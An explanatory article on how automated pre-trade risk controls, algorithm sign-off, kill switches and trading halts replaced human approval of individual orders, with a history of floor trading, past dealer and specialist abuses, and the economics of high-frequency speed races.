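# How automated pre-trade risk controls replaced human approval of trades

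## Orders, order books and the points where a trade can be checked

A pre-trade control is an automated check on an order to buy or sell a security or a futures contract. Software compares the order with preset limits, such as a maximum size or a permitted price range, and can reject it before it reaches an exchange. A broker or floor trader used to handle each order and could decline to carry it out. Programs now send most orders to electronic markets, and other programs check them. People test the programs, choose the limits, watch the trading and deal with exceptions.

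How much human approval remains in that arrangement depends on what happens to an order on its way to the market and on what counts as approval.

### One order for 500 shares

An investor decides to buy 500 shares of a company and enters the order on the website of a broker-dealer, a US firm registered to trade securities for customers, for itself or both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Trade Execution* (2013) that the order goes to the broker, not directly to a market, and that the broker chooses where to execute it. The broker can send it to an exchange, to an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at prices it quotes publicly. The broker can also fill it from its own stock of shares. A program called a router usually makes the choice, which can affect the price the customer gets.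 In the SEC's example, a customer selling 500 shares quoted at $20 gets $25 more if the broker finds a buyer at $20.05, though the price may move during the search.

The exchange the router picks keeps an order book, a list of all buy and sell orders still waiting for a match. The highest price among the waiting buyers is the bid, the lowest price among the waiting sellers is the offer (or ask), and the gap between them is the spread. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives a sample book for Microsoft with a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, a spread of seven-tenths of a cent. A market maker keeps orders on both sides of the book and hopes to earn the spread repeatedly. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes this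 rule, known as price-time priority, in detail.

The investor has to choose an order type. Suppose sellers have posted 300 shares at $20.00 and another 400 at $20.01. A market order for 500 shares, which takes the best price available, buys 300 at $20.00 and 200 at $20.01, for a total of $10,002. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept. With a limit of $20.00, it buys the first 300 shares, and the other 200 wait in the book as the new bid. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* explains that a market order generally executes at once but at no guaranteed price, while a limit order protects the price but may never execute.

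Trades happen at the price of the order that was already waiting, so if the investor types a limit of $25 by mistake, those 500 shares still cost $10,002. But if the investor also types 500,000 shares, the order buys everything on offer up to $25, and the mistake becomes expensive within moments.

(The "limit" in a limit order is one customer's instruction about price. A risk limit is a number that a firm sets for a whole class of orders or positions. The two have little in common apart from the word.)

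### Large orders and fast ones

A pension fund that wants 500,000 shares buys them in small pieces, because other traders would see a single large order and the price would move. The fund's portfolio manager enters the full order, called the parent order, into an order management system, which applies the fund's compliance rules. A trader then passes it to a broker's algorithm, which splits it into many small child orders and sends them to trading venues over minutes or hours.

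Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, studied four standard algorithms that one large broker ran for 961 institutions between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 of stock, to be traded over 84 minutes. Clients sent 2.3 million parent orders, which the algorithms turned into more than 300 million child orders, about 130 for each parent. The algorithms averaged roughly ten child orders a second over some 1,260 trading days of six and a half hours. A trader at a client institution can watch the child orders appear on a screen, but a person made the decision to send only the parent order, not each child order.

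Other traders compete on latency, the delay between an event, such as a price change, and the moment a trading system's response reaches the market. A market maker offering shares at $20.00 when news makes them worth $20.05 races to cancel that offer before somebody else buys at the old price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found such races on the London Stock Exchange about once a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They could count the races because their data included the losers' messages, which ordinary order book records leave out.

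High-frequency trading is automated trading that depends on very low latency and sends many short-lived orders. This is a working description because the term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The fastest systems run on specialised chips in the exchange's own data centre. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about processor design, gives the record as 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between the last bit of market data required for a decision and the first bit of the order.

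### Five points of control

An order can be refused at several points between the first idea for a trading program and the market close. These points differ in timing and in what is judged.

| Point of control | What is at issue | When | Who or what decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-order approval | One order | Before it goes to the market | A person, such as a broker or trader | Seconds at best |
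| Pre-trade control | Each order, as a member of a class | The last step before the venue | Software, using limits that people chose | Under a microsecond on the fastest systems |
| Pre-deployment sign-off | A program | Before it trades live, and again before substantial updates | A designated person, after testing | As long as the tests take |
| Live monitoring with a kill switch | A running program, its open orders and the resulting position | During trading | Traders and risk staff, prompted by automated alerts | Seconds for the alert, then human reaction time |
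| Trading halt | One instrument or the whole market | After prices have moved sharply | The venue or a regulator, mostly by preset rule | Seconds |

Per-order approval is useful because the person can draw on anything they happen to know, even if nobody listed it beforehand as something to check. The client may have placed the same order an hour ago, the quantity may look as if it has one zero too many, or the company may be about to publish its results. But reviewing each order this way takes time, and at ten child orders a second one person could not even read them all.

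A pre-trade control can run in the time available because it is part of the trading system. *FinHardBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can design trading hardware, explains that a high-frequency system usually receives the data packet, decodes it, rebuilds the order book, computes a trading signal, checks risk and then sends the order. In the United States, such risk checks are compulsory for any broker-dealer with market access, meaning the ability to send orders directly to a venue under a member firm's identifier. The SEC's rule (2010) requires controls that block orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds" or look erroneous. These thresholds are the most exposure the firm will allow a customer or take on itself. Because they are set in advance, the human decision comes before the order.

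Sign-off on the algorithm itself moves the decision earlier still. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the main EU rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before deployment and before any substantial update. The firm must record who made each change and who approved it. The testing requirements do not cover an algorithm that only picks investments, if its orders go to market solely by non-automated means and with human intervention. The stated reason is that testing should match the harm an algorithm could do to the market, and the drafters evidently thought human intervention reduced that harm enough to justify the exemption.

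The UK's version of the same regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, requires the trader in charge of a live algorithm to monitor it in real time. A risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor it too. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but an algorithm can send many orders in that time. The SEC's 2010 release considers a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nothing stopped it sooner, it could send 5,000 orders worth $30 million before an alert had to appear, and reading the alert would take more time.

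At that stage, the firm can use a kill switch, which stops a system from sending orders and cancels those still open. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects a firm to be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. A kill switch does not reverse orders that have already traded, so the firm must sell the resulting position or keep it.

The British text also combines machine and human control. After a set number of repeated executions, an algorithmic strategy must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

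A trading halt acts on the market rather than on individual orders. If the price of a US-listed stock reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes, regardless of who sent the orders or how sensible each one looked alone. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, published by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains that every trading venue must observe the pause. The stock's listing exchange can extend it by five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

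### Approving a case and setting a limit

A person approves an order only if they judge that particular order and have the power to refuse it. Someone who studies the order but cannot stop it is only an observer. An order recorded as approved has not been approved if nobody with the power to stop it considered it.

By this definition, sign-off is an approval, but the manager is approving a program. The manager has seen test results but none of the orders the program will send. Pressing a kill switch is also a judgment on a particular case, but it comes after the program has started sending orders.

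A limit applies a judgment that a person made in advance, perhaps a year before the order arrived and without knowing anything about it. Shen (2021), in *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls*, gives an invented example in which an algorithm has a control, one of 280, that rejects any parent order above $128 million. Two lines of code check whether the order's value exceeds the limit and, if it does, mark the order as rejected. Shen then asks who chose 128 million, who validated it, where the reasons are written down and who can overwrite the number.

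This control would pass a $127 million order from a client who meant to type $12.7 million, but reject a $129 million order whose size the client and the broker's sales trader had both confirmed by telephone. A person reviewing these orders would have made the opposite decisions. Any single limit will sort some orders wrongly, however carefully it is set, so Shen advises firms to keep adjusting the limit. If it rejects many legitimate orders, it may be too low. If the largest order in recent quarters came to only 30% of the limit, the firm could lower it and catch more typing errors.

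A person who sets a limit approves and refuses orders in advance, but only by description. Whoever set the $128 million limit refused all "parent orders above $128 million". A $129 million order fits that description even if it has some other feature that would have changed the person's answer. How much this matters depends on the control. Very little is lost by deciding beforehand to block purchases of a heavily traded stock at double its current price, because it is hard to think of a fact that would make such an order a good idea. With a cap on size, facts that the limit ignores can change whether an order should go through. Limits also have advantages. The person choosing one can take a week over it with no client waiting, and the ten-thousandth order of the day gets exactly the same treatment as the first.

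Regulators do not treat automated limits and per-order approval as interchangeable. The FCA lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. This is full per-order approval, kept for cases where the limit was wrong or may have been wrong. In Shen's example, the $129 million order can legitimately reach the market only this way. Nobody reviews the $127 million order, because the controls did not flag it.

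Suppose a trader's system shows a warning on every order above $10 million and holds the order until the trader clicks "confirm". Traders and regulators call this control a soft block, as opposed to a hard block, which the individual trader cannot override. If the trader clicks every time without reading, nobody has judged the order, even though the trader could have refused it and the click looks like approval from outside. The soft block delays the order by a second and attaches a name to the trade, which may help an investigator later but does nothing to stop a bad order.

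The case is harder to classify if the trader glances at each warning, but only to see whether the size is above $50 million, a figure the trader settled on months ago. The trader is then mostly applying a limit by hand, more slowly and less reliably than software would. But the trader might still notice something odd that no one thought to write into a rule, so this probably counts as a weak form of approval.

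The firm's log shows the same click in all these cases. The firm can partly test for the difference by asking Shen's question about rejection rates of people as well as of limits. If a trader released 10,000 orders that had triggered warnings in a year and refused none, either all the orders were sound or the trader was not reading the warnings. The time between each warning and the click would help the firm tell which.

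## How human order handling on trading floors ended

In the early 1990s, a large order for a stock listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) passed through several people before it traded. A brokerage's trading desk telephoned the order to the firm's booth at the edge of the floor. Booth staff paged the firm's floor broker, who called back from one of the floor's yellow telephones and then walked to the post where the stock traded. The broker either traded with the other brokers there (the crowd) or left the order with the specialist, the dealer in charge of that stock. *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) describes this route and reports that firms used it mostly for orders that needed special care, because it took so much labour.

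Keith and Grody explain in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that specialists executed orders that brokers had left with them, ran the auction at the post and helped brokers find someone to trade with. If nobody else would take the other side, the specialist traded as a dealer.

Futures traders in Chicago worked in pits, stepped rings in which hundreds of people could see and hear one another. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), a history of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, describes how an order was handled there. The customer telephoned a member firm, whose booth staff passed the order to a broker in the pit by headset, hand signal or a paper slip carried by a runner. The broker shouted or signalled the order, and a trader accepted it by voice or with a look and a gesture.

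Nasdaq, the other large US stock market, had no trading floor. Buyers and sellers telephoned its dealers to ask for a price and trade (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014, *Insurgent capitalism*).

### What a handler could notice

On all these routes, someone other than the customer had to understand the order to pass it on. In the Chicago pits, traders called out only the last digit of a price because everyone present knew the rest. A broker could hardly have called out an order priced far from the market without stopping to ask what the customer meant.

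The NYSE also formally required a Floor Official to approve any trade priced too far from the previous one. The limit was a dollar for stocks under $20 and two dollars for others. This worked much like a soft block, except that someone other than the person who wanted to make the trade had to release it.

Handlers could also wait or decline to trade. A floor broker "worked" a large order by showing it to the crowd a little at a time, and a dealer on the telephone could refuse a trade. Handlers also knew the people involved. The same traders stood in the same Chicago pit for years, which one of them compared to being in high school forever. They made deals by voice or gesture, so a trader who later denied a losing deal risked a reputation they needed every day. Another trader told MacKenzie that the skill included knowing "who's going to panic and who needs to have something".

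People who handled orders caused errors as well as catching them. Leo Melamed, who led the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's move to electronic trading, said he changed his mind about it one day in 1986, when he watched runners hurrying to the pit and dropping some of the orders on the floor.

### Machines delivered the order and people decided

The NYSE automated the delivery of orders to specialists' posts long before it automated trading itself. Its Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), introduced in 1976, and its successor, SuperDot, introduced in 1984, sent orders electronically from member firms to the specialist. By 1992, about 75% of the orders that reached specialists came through SuperDot, but they made up only 28% of share volume because floor brokers still carried the large orders.

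A market order sent this way appeared on the specialist's screen and waited for the specialist to act. According to Hasbrouck and colleagues, the system almost never executed an order by itself. The exceptions were odd lots (fewer than 100 shares, or the leftover part of a larger order) and small orders that had been "stopped" for more than 30 minutes, meaning the specialist had guaranteed a price while looking for a better one. An ordinary small order therefore no longer went through a booth clerk or a floor broker, but the specialist still handled it before it traded.

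Keith and Grody give two reasons why the NYSE did not automate further. First, automating the floor was politically difficult. Most companies automate the work of staff with little power, but the people on the NYSE floor were independent and often wealthy, and some sat on the exchange's board, so the exchange had to persuade them. Second, the exchange considered the price itself its product. Businesses that never traded there relied on its prices, so a faster process would not have been worthwhile if it made those prices less trustworthy. Critics wanted faster change, and Nowak's *A Failure of Communication* called the exchange an anachronism and argued for closing the floor.

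Nasdaq had also begun by automating only part of the trading process. In 1963 the SEC worried that it could not properly oversee a market run on telephone calls and paper slips, and suggested that a central computer collect dealers' quotes. The dealers' association launched such a system in 1971, which showed quotes on screens while people continued to trade by telephone.

Traders left London's floor more suddenly. Until 1986, jobbers on the floor of the London Stock Exchange held stock and quoted prices, and brokers dealt with them for clients. On October 27 of that year, a set of reforms known as Big Bang ended the separation of the two roles and abolished fixed commissions, and the exchange introduced a screen system called SEAQ. Trading moved to terminals almost at once. City AM's *Inside Big Bang* reports that some firms had doubted this would happen and had asked to keep their places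 on the floor. The broker Alasdair Haynes, quoted in City AM's *On this day*, remembered "a complete hush" there that Monday. Clemons and Weber (1990), in *London's Big Bang*, count the swift departure from the floor among the reforms' most important results.

But SEAQ only displayed quotes. Brokers and dealers still negotiated their trades by telephone, according to *Transaction costs dealer markets*, a study of the London market, so a person still agreed to each one. In October 1997, 11 years after floor trading ended, the exchange replaced this arrangement with an electronic order book, at first only for its top 100 shares. Euromoney's *London Stock Exchange the big fizzle* described the change as the biggest since Big Bang.

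### October 1987

Nasdaq's dealers built the Small Order Execution System (SOES) in 1984 to save on labour. It let retail brokers send small customer orders electronically and have them filled at a dealer's quoted price. When share prices collapsed in October 1987, some dealers stopped processing SOES orders, and customers who telephoned instead often got no answer. The SEC then pushed Nasdaq to make dealers' quotes binding. From the end of June 1988, dealers had to fill any SOES order at their quoted price, up to 1,000 shares in heavily traded stocks.

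The SEC deliberately took away dealers' power to approve or refuse each order because they had refused orders when customers most needed to trade.

The NYSE reacted to the same crash in the opposite way. It asked member firms to stop using SuperDot for index arbitrage, which exploits gaps between the price of stock index futures and the prices of the shares in the index. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* noted that many firms relied on SuperDot to send baskets of orders in a split second. Anyone who wanted to make these trades now had to use slower, manual routes, and the exchange evidently valued human handling because it slowed them down.

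The SOES rule led professional traders to watch the screens more closely than the dealers did and to trade against any quote that a dealer was slow to update. Neither Nasdaq nor the SEC had expected this. By the mid-1990s, more than 2,000 people were trading this way full time. The dealers called them "SOES bandits" and tried, through rule changes and lawsuits, to regain the right to refuse their orders.

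### Whose side the handlers were on

It is hard to sympathize with the dealers given how they used their discretion. US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar at the time. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every dealer quotes only in quarters, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents, although competition might have cut it to 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost $250 with a 25-cent spread, compared with $125 at 12.5 cents.

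Prices can cluster on round numbers without collusion. To test whether this explained the dealers' quotes on Nasdaq, the SEC compared them in its 1996 report with quotes on Instinet, a private electronic system where dealers and large institutions traded anonymously. The same dealers, quoting the same stocks, used odd and even eighths about equally on Instinet, and about 85% of their quotes there were better than the best price on Nasdaq's public screens. Because the stocks and the dealers were identical, the difference is very difficult to explain by anything except the convention.

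Dealers who broke the convention received harassing phone calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had agreed to it in a meeting. Dealers testified that they had learned it from senior colleagues as a matter of professional ethics. Dealers eventually paid a reported $910 million to settle claims.

The report also shows how the abilities that made handlers useful could harm customers. Dealers knew their customers, and some told rival dealers the size of a customer's order and occasionally the customer's name. They could refuse to trade, and some refused selectively to punish people they disliked. Some also delayed reporting their trades for their own benefit.

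Chicago had a similar problem. Pit brokers could trade for themselves as well as for customers, and brokers who pooled their fees were widely suspected of steering profitable customer orders to one another. Four FBI agents worked undercover at the city's two big futures exchanges, and in August 1989 prosecutors obtained indictments against 45 traders and a clerk.

NYSE specialists had a stricter duty than either group. They had to match customers' orders with each other whenever possible and could trade for themselves only when the market needed it. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) describes how specialists at all seven specialist firms on the exchange ignored this duty between 1999 and 2003. An SEC settlement announcement (2004) explains one common version, in which a specialist with one customer selling and another buying would buy from the seller, then sell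 to the buyer at a higher price. If those prices were $20.00 and $20.05, the specialist made five cents a share, though the customers could have traded directly with each other. The SEC put the harm to customers at more than $158 million. The firms gave up that amount and paid another $90 million in penalties; the first five to settle neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The NYSE had software to detect this, but its settings were poorly chosen and poorly maintained. The software raised an alert only if the customer's order had been on the specialist's screen for a set time, at first 90 seconds and later 60. It also ignored cases in which the spread was under 6.25 cents, a threshold the exchange kept until June 2002, almost a year and a half after stocks had begun trading in single cents. It therefore missed specialists who acted quickly or for small sums. The exchange's internal auditors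 had warned about the 90-second setting in 1999. Even with these settings, the system produced close to 4,000 alerts in four years, of which staff referred about 200 for investigation.

The benefits of human order handling cannot really be weighed against its abuses. Abuses left trades, quotes and tape recordings that economists and prosecutors could count. When a clerk queried an absurd order and the customer corrected it, there was no bad trade to count, so the record probably understates the safety that handlers provided. However, handlers also had a financial interest in the orders they judged. A program that compares a price with a limit uses far less information than a floor broker did, but it does not trade for its own account.

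### Markets without a handler

Josh Levine, a programmer, and Jeffrey Citron, a trader, set up Island in the offices of a Manhattan firm that employed SOES bandits. They had noticed that one of their users often wanted to sell at the same price at which another wanted to buy, but Nasdaq's dealers would not let either trade inside the spread. From February 1996, Island's computer matched such orders automatically. If someone offered 1,000 shares at $22⅜ and someone else entered an order to buy 500 at that price, the trade happened without a dealer's involvement.

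Island answered a nearby user's order in about two thousandths of a second, while Instinet could take up to two seconds. By February 2002, Island handled 9.6% of trading in Nasdaq stocks. Instinet bought Island that year, and Nasdaq bought the combined business in 2005. Nasdaq's own matching system came to be derived from Island's.

The Merc took longer. Melamed first worried that traders in East Asia could send their orders to London's futures exchange while it was night in Chicago. His answer was Globex, an electronic system for trading outside pit hours. The Merc's members approved it in 1987 on condition that it would never compete with the pits while they were open. Globex started in 1992 and attracted little business at first, and a former employee of a Japanese bank remembered the terminals mainly for the dust on them.

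The rival Chicago Board of Trade planned a system, Aurora, that would have preserved much more of human dealing. It was to show each trader as an icon in a simulated pit, so that users could choose whom to trade with. One of Melamed's allies told MacKenzie that the Board's people "wanted to pick their brother-in-law". The Board dropped Aurora because the international data links of the time were too slow. Globex showed only anonymous prices and quantities and filled orders by price-time priority. This was partly because of technical limits, but Melamed and his allies also preferred it, since they were fighting the broker groups and saw no reason to rebuild the brokers' favouritism in software.

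Nasdaq's dealers wanted cheaper order handling, the SEC wanted meaningful quotes, and the Merc wanted orders from Asia. Speed had little to do with most of these decisions. Customers also wanted to save money. In *Trading at the Speed of Light*, quoted in a Cato Institute review, MacKenzie notes that a bank could now enter orders at its own terminal instead of paying a broker to bring them to market. Coban, in *Book Review* (2020), similarly concludes from Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra's *Automating Finance*, a history of stock exchanges in Britain and the United States, that automation there came gradually, through the work of building and connecting systems.

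Speed became decisive once electronic markets were busy. In 1997 the Merc launched the E-Mini, a small futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that traded on Globex even while the pit was open. Five E-Minis were worth one pit contract, so traders at terminals above the pit could profit from any difference in price if they traded before others did. Some used reprogrammed joysticks because typing was too slow.

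At that stage a person still entered each order. The exchanges had assumed this would continue, and Nasdaq originally banned direct connections between its system and customers' computers. Christopher Steiner describes in *Automate This* (2012) how Thomas Peterffy, an options trader who later founded Interactive Brokers, got around the ban in 1987 with a machine that pressed the keys of a Nasdaq terminal. Chicago firms did the same in software, using programs that read the data meant for the Globex screen and sent back imitation keystrokes. Island instead published instructions for connecting a trading program directly. One program could now send an order and another could match it at the venue without anyone having to look at it.

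### The NYSE between 2005 and 2009

The NYSE kept human order handling longer than the other big US stock markets, partly because US rules protected its quotes against trade-throughs. A trade-through occurs when one market fills an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. The old rules protected the NYSE's quotes even though a specialist had to act on them by hand, so a faster market could not ignore a better price on the NYSE floor. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended the protection for manual quotes. Under the new rule, a quote was protected only if computers could trade against it immediately. In October 2006 the NYSE began to offer automated access to its quotes as part of its Hybrid Market, which combined electronic and floor trading.

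The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) gives figures from before and after the change.

| Stocks listed on the NYSE | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the NYSE took to execute a small order that could trade at once | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion (January to October) |
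| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (January to October) |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (January to October) |

A specialist can look at an order and decide what to do with it in ten seconds, but has almost no time to do so when the average is 0.7 seconds. In a trading day of six and a half hours, 22.1 million trades average about 940 per second.

The NYSE probably lost market share partly because it was slow. But some of the volume that left likely went to NYSE Arca, formerly Archipelago, an electronic rival that the NYSE had bought. In September 2009, Arca handled 13.2% of all US share trading, close to the NYSE's own 14.7%. The SEC did not treat any of these numbers as proof that long-term investors were better or worse off.

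### What is left of the floors

Few trading floors remain, and Pardo-Guerra's *Automating Finance* calls them "a thing of the past." By 2014, people completed only a very small minority of US share trades, according to MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra. The NYSE still has a floor, where floor brokers and designated market makers, the successors to the specialists, are most useful at the opening and closing auctions. Some options still trade by open outcry in Chicago.

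The Merc's largest pit, for Eurodollar futures (bets on dollar interest rates), survived until the exchange threatened in 2004 to close it unless a quarter of the trading moved to Globex. The pit then emptied faster than the exchange's leaders had expected. One trader told MacKenzie that his partner kept going to the pit and stood on its steps all day, almost alone.

Some customs of the trading pit survived in electronic trading. Eurodollar prices moved slowly, and on Globex a few huge orders could stay at the front of the queue all day and keep other traders' orders from being filled. About a year after the move to Globex, the Merc stopped filling Eurodollar orders strictly in order of arrival and began dividing each incoming order among everyone quoting the best price, in proportion to the size of their orders. MacKenzie could not establish whether the exchange meant to copy the pit or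 just wanted more people to take part. After the Merc merged with the Board of Trade in 2007, it added a rule that the first trader to improve on the current price would have their whole order filled before the others shared the rest, as Eurodollar traders had expected of one another in the pit.

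## Why competition on speed left no time to approve each order

The usual explanation for the end of per-order approval is that it made firms too slow to compete. When news changes what a stock or futures contract is worth, the first firm to react gets the profit. Trading systems now react far faster than people can, so a firm that has a person approve every order reacts too late and loses that business.

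The argument is sound for the kind of trading it describes, but in London in 2015 such trading made up only about a fifth of all trading in large companies' shares. People had stopped approving individual orders in most of the other trading too.

### A model of the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model a market maker who posts a bid and an offer on either side of a stock's value. If the spread is s, an investor who buys or sells pays the market maker s/2. When public news moves the value, other firms try to trade against the old quotes before the market maker can cancel them, a practice traders call sniping. An exchange processes messages one at a time, so even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and reacts equally well, one of them gets the profit.

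Competition between market makers settles the spread where the income from investors equals the amount at stake in sniping:

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

On the left, λ_invest is the number of investor trades per minute, and the market maker earns s/2 on each. On the right, λ_jump is the number of times per minute that news moves the value, and J is the size of the move in either direction. Sniping is profitable only if the move is larger than half the spread, which has probability Pr(J > s/2). The last term is the average amount by which such moves exceed half the spread, which is what the market maker loses on each share.

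Suppose every trade is for one share, four investors trade each minute, and the value jumps by 10 cents once a minute. The equation becomes 4 × s/2 = 10 − s/2, so the spread, s, is 4 cents. The market maker collects 2 cents from each of the four investors, or 8 cents a minute. A sniper can make 10 − 2 = 8 cents on each jump.

When N equally fast firms compete, with one posting quotes and the others sniping, each sniper wins one race in N and averages 8/N cents a minute. The firm that posts quotes collects 8 cents a minute from investors but cancels too late in all but one race in N, so it also keeps 8/N cents. Four firms would earn 2 cents a minute each, before paying for the cables, chips and programmers that make them fast.

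A firm that takes five seconds to approve an order wins none of these races as a sniper. If it posts quotes and takes as long to withdraw them, it loses 8 cents on every jump, which cancels the 8 cents it earns from investors and leaves nothing to pay the approver. Changing the spread does not help. If the firm quotes a spread of 6 cents, investors trade with a competitor quoting 4. With a spread of 2 cents, it would earn 4 cents a minute from investors and lose 9 to snipers.

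The firm could let software cancel old quotes and have a person approve only the new ones. It would be out of the market for five seconds after every cancellation. That might be bearable with one jump a minute, but real quotes change much more often. On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, firms and the exchange sent each other about 150,000 messages per stock per day, or roughly five a second.

The firms' own reaction times do not appear in the equation. If every firm took five seconds to approve an order, the winner of each race would still gain 8 cents, and any firm could win more races by cutting its approval time to four seconds. The same would be true if approval took five thousandths or five millionths of a second. A firm that valued human approval could therefore keep it only if all its rivals did too or it stopped competing in these races.

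### Measuring the races in London

The study of London races by Aquilina and colleagues is the best test of the model. Britain's FCA used its legal powers to obtain the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timestamped each message, so the researchers knew their order of arrival.

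The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against, or cancel, orders in the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a response to it, which usually meant within about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The first successful message beat the first failed one by 79 microseconds on average, with a median of 46. The average FTSE 100 stock had 537 races a day, which together lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for 22% of trading volume. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

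A typical race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the price had moved against the winner one second later. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost to everyone else at roughly half a basis point of the value traded, or £50 on a £1 million trade. They estimate that ending the races would cut the cost investors pay through the spread by 17%, and that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year ($2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The global figure is much less certain than the count of races, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of British data.

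Six firms won 82% of the races but had posted only 42% of the orders that racers traded against, so slower participants still supplied most of those orders. The model allows for this because slow firms in it break even. In the London data, firms that posted orders lost money on them during races and made a modest amount the rest of the time.

So a slow firm can stay in business, and the third step of the argument is a little too strong. But the slow firm gives up the profit from racing, and its remaining margin is too small to pay someone to read every order. Some brokers would not accept even the few microseconds of delay that an automated check added.

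### Human reaction time and the latest figures

Most people need between a fifth and a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, a task that involves no judgment. About 2,500 average London races would fit into a fifth of a second. Reading an order and deciding whether it makes sense takes at least several seconds.

The gap has grown since 2015. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, measured how quickly orders followed trades in Euro Stoxx 50 futures on the Eurex exchange from January to August 2025. These futures track the share prices of large European companies. The fastest group of traders, whose programs run on specialised chips, mostly reacted in 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds. A second group, using optimised software, took 4.4 to 4.8 microseconds.

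For everyone else the typical figure was between 107 and 218 thousandths of a second. The similarity to human reaction time is probably a coincidence, because the researchers matched every order to the most recent trade. Even an order sent for an unrelated reason therefore has a "reaction time" in their data.

Deutsche Börse's own figures for the leaders are lower still. Its *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) shows around ten firms responding to market data in under 2,830 nanoseconds in the most active products. The exchange's infrastructure takes 2,787 nanoseconds of that, so the firms' own equipment takes at most 43. In Global Trading's *The need for speed*, the chief executive of Exegy, which sells trading technology, put the top firms at nine nanoseconds, in which light travels less than three metres.

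The price and quantity may arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the start of a packet of market data. The fastest firms cannot wait that long, so their chips begin sending an order when the first bits come in, a technique called speculative triggering. If the rest of the packet is of no interest, the chip changes the destination of the half-sent order to an address where the exchange discards it. Eurex introduced such addresses in July 2020. An order can therefore be on its way before the firm's system has received the price, and so before there is any decision for a person to approve.

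Firms now quarrel over much smaller advantages. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accused rivals of sending malformed packets to Eurex to get a head start, which Mosaic measured at up to 6.4 nanoseconds in laboratory tests. Eurex denied any breach of its rules. It later announced that its limits on network traffic would cover more kinds of packet from April 20, 2026. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* expected this to end the practice, but Eurex said it was only clarifying existing limits.

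More complicated programs are slower, but still too fast for a person to review each order. A comment posted under NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* reports audited results from April 2026 in which a neural network of a kind used in trading produced 99% of its answers in under two microseconds.

The head of another vendor, Magmio, told Global Trading that there is "a market for every latency bracket" and that firms outside the top group can still profit. Magmio sells chip software to such firms, so he has an interest in making this claim, but the London figures on slower participants are consistent with it. But the brackets he described run from tens of nanoseconds to microseconds, which is too short for a person to approve an order. Global Trading also found that traders modified over 17% of Eurex's DAX futures orders within a thousandth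 of a second in 2024, up from 11% in 2019, so those orders changed before anyone could have reviewed them.

### Orders that could have waited

Speed is not the whole explanation, because people did not approve each order even where a few seconds make little difference. For an average parent order, the algorithms that Beason and Wahal studied sent one child order every 39 seconds, which would have given a trader plenty of time to review and approve each one.

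The difficulty was the number of orders running at once. With ten child orders a second across all clients and five seconds to review each, the broker would have needed 50 people working without a break. If each reviewer cost $100 an hour, reviewing every child order would have added about $18 to the cost of an average parent order of $287,000, or about $8 million a year in total.

Eighteen dollars is a small sum on such an order, but at about 0.6 of a basis point it is slightly more than the estimated cost of all the racing in London. The client would also have got little for the money, because a person had already decided on the parent order and the average child order was for about $2,200 of stock.

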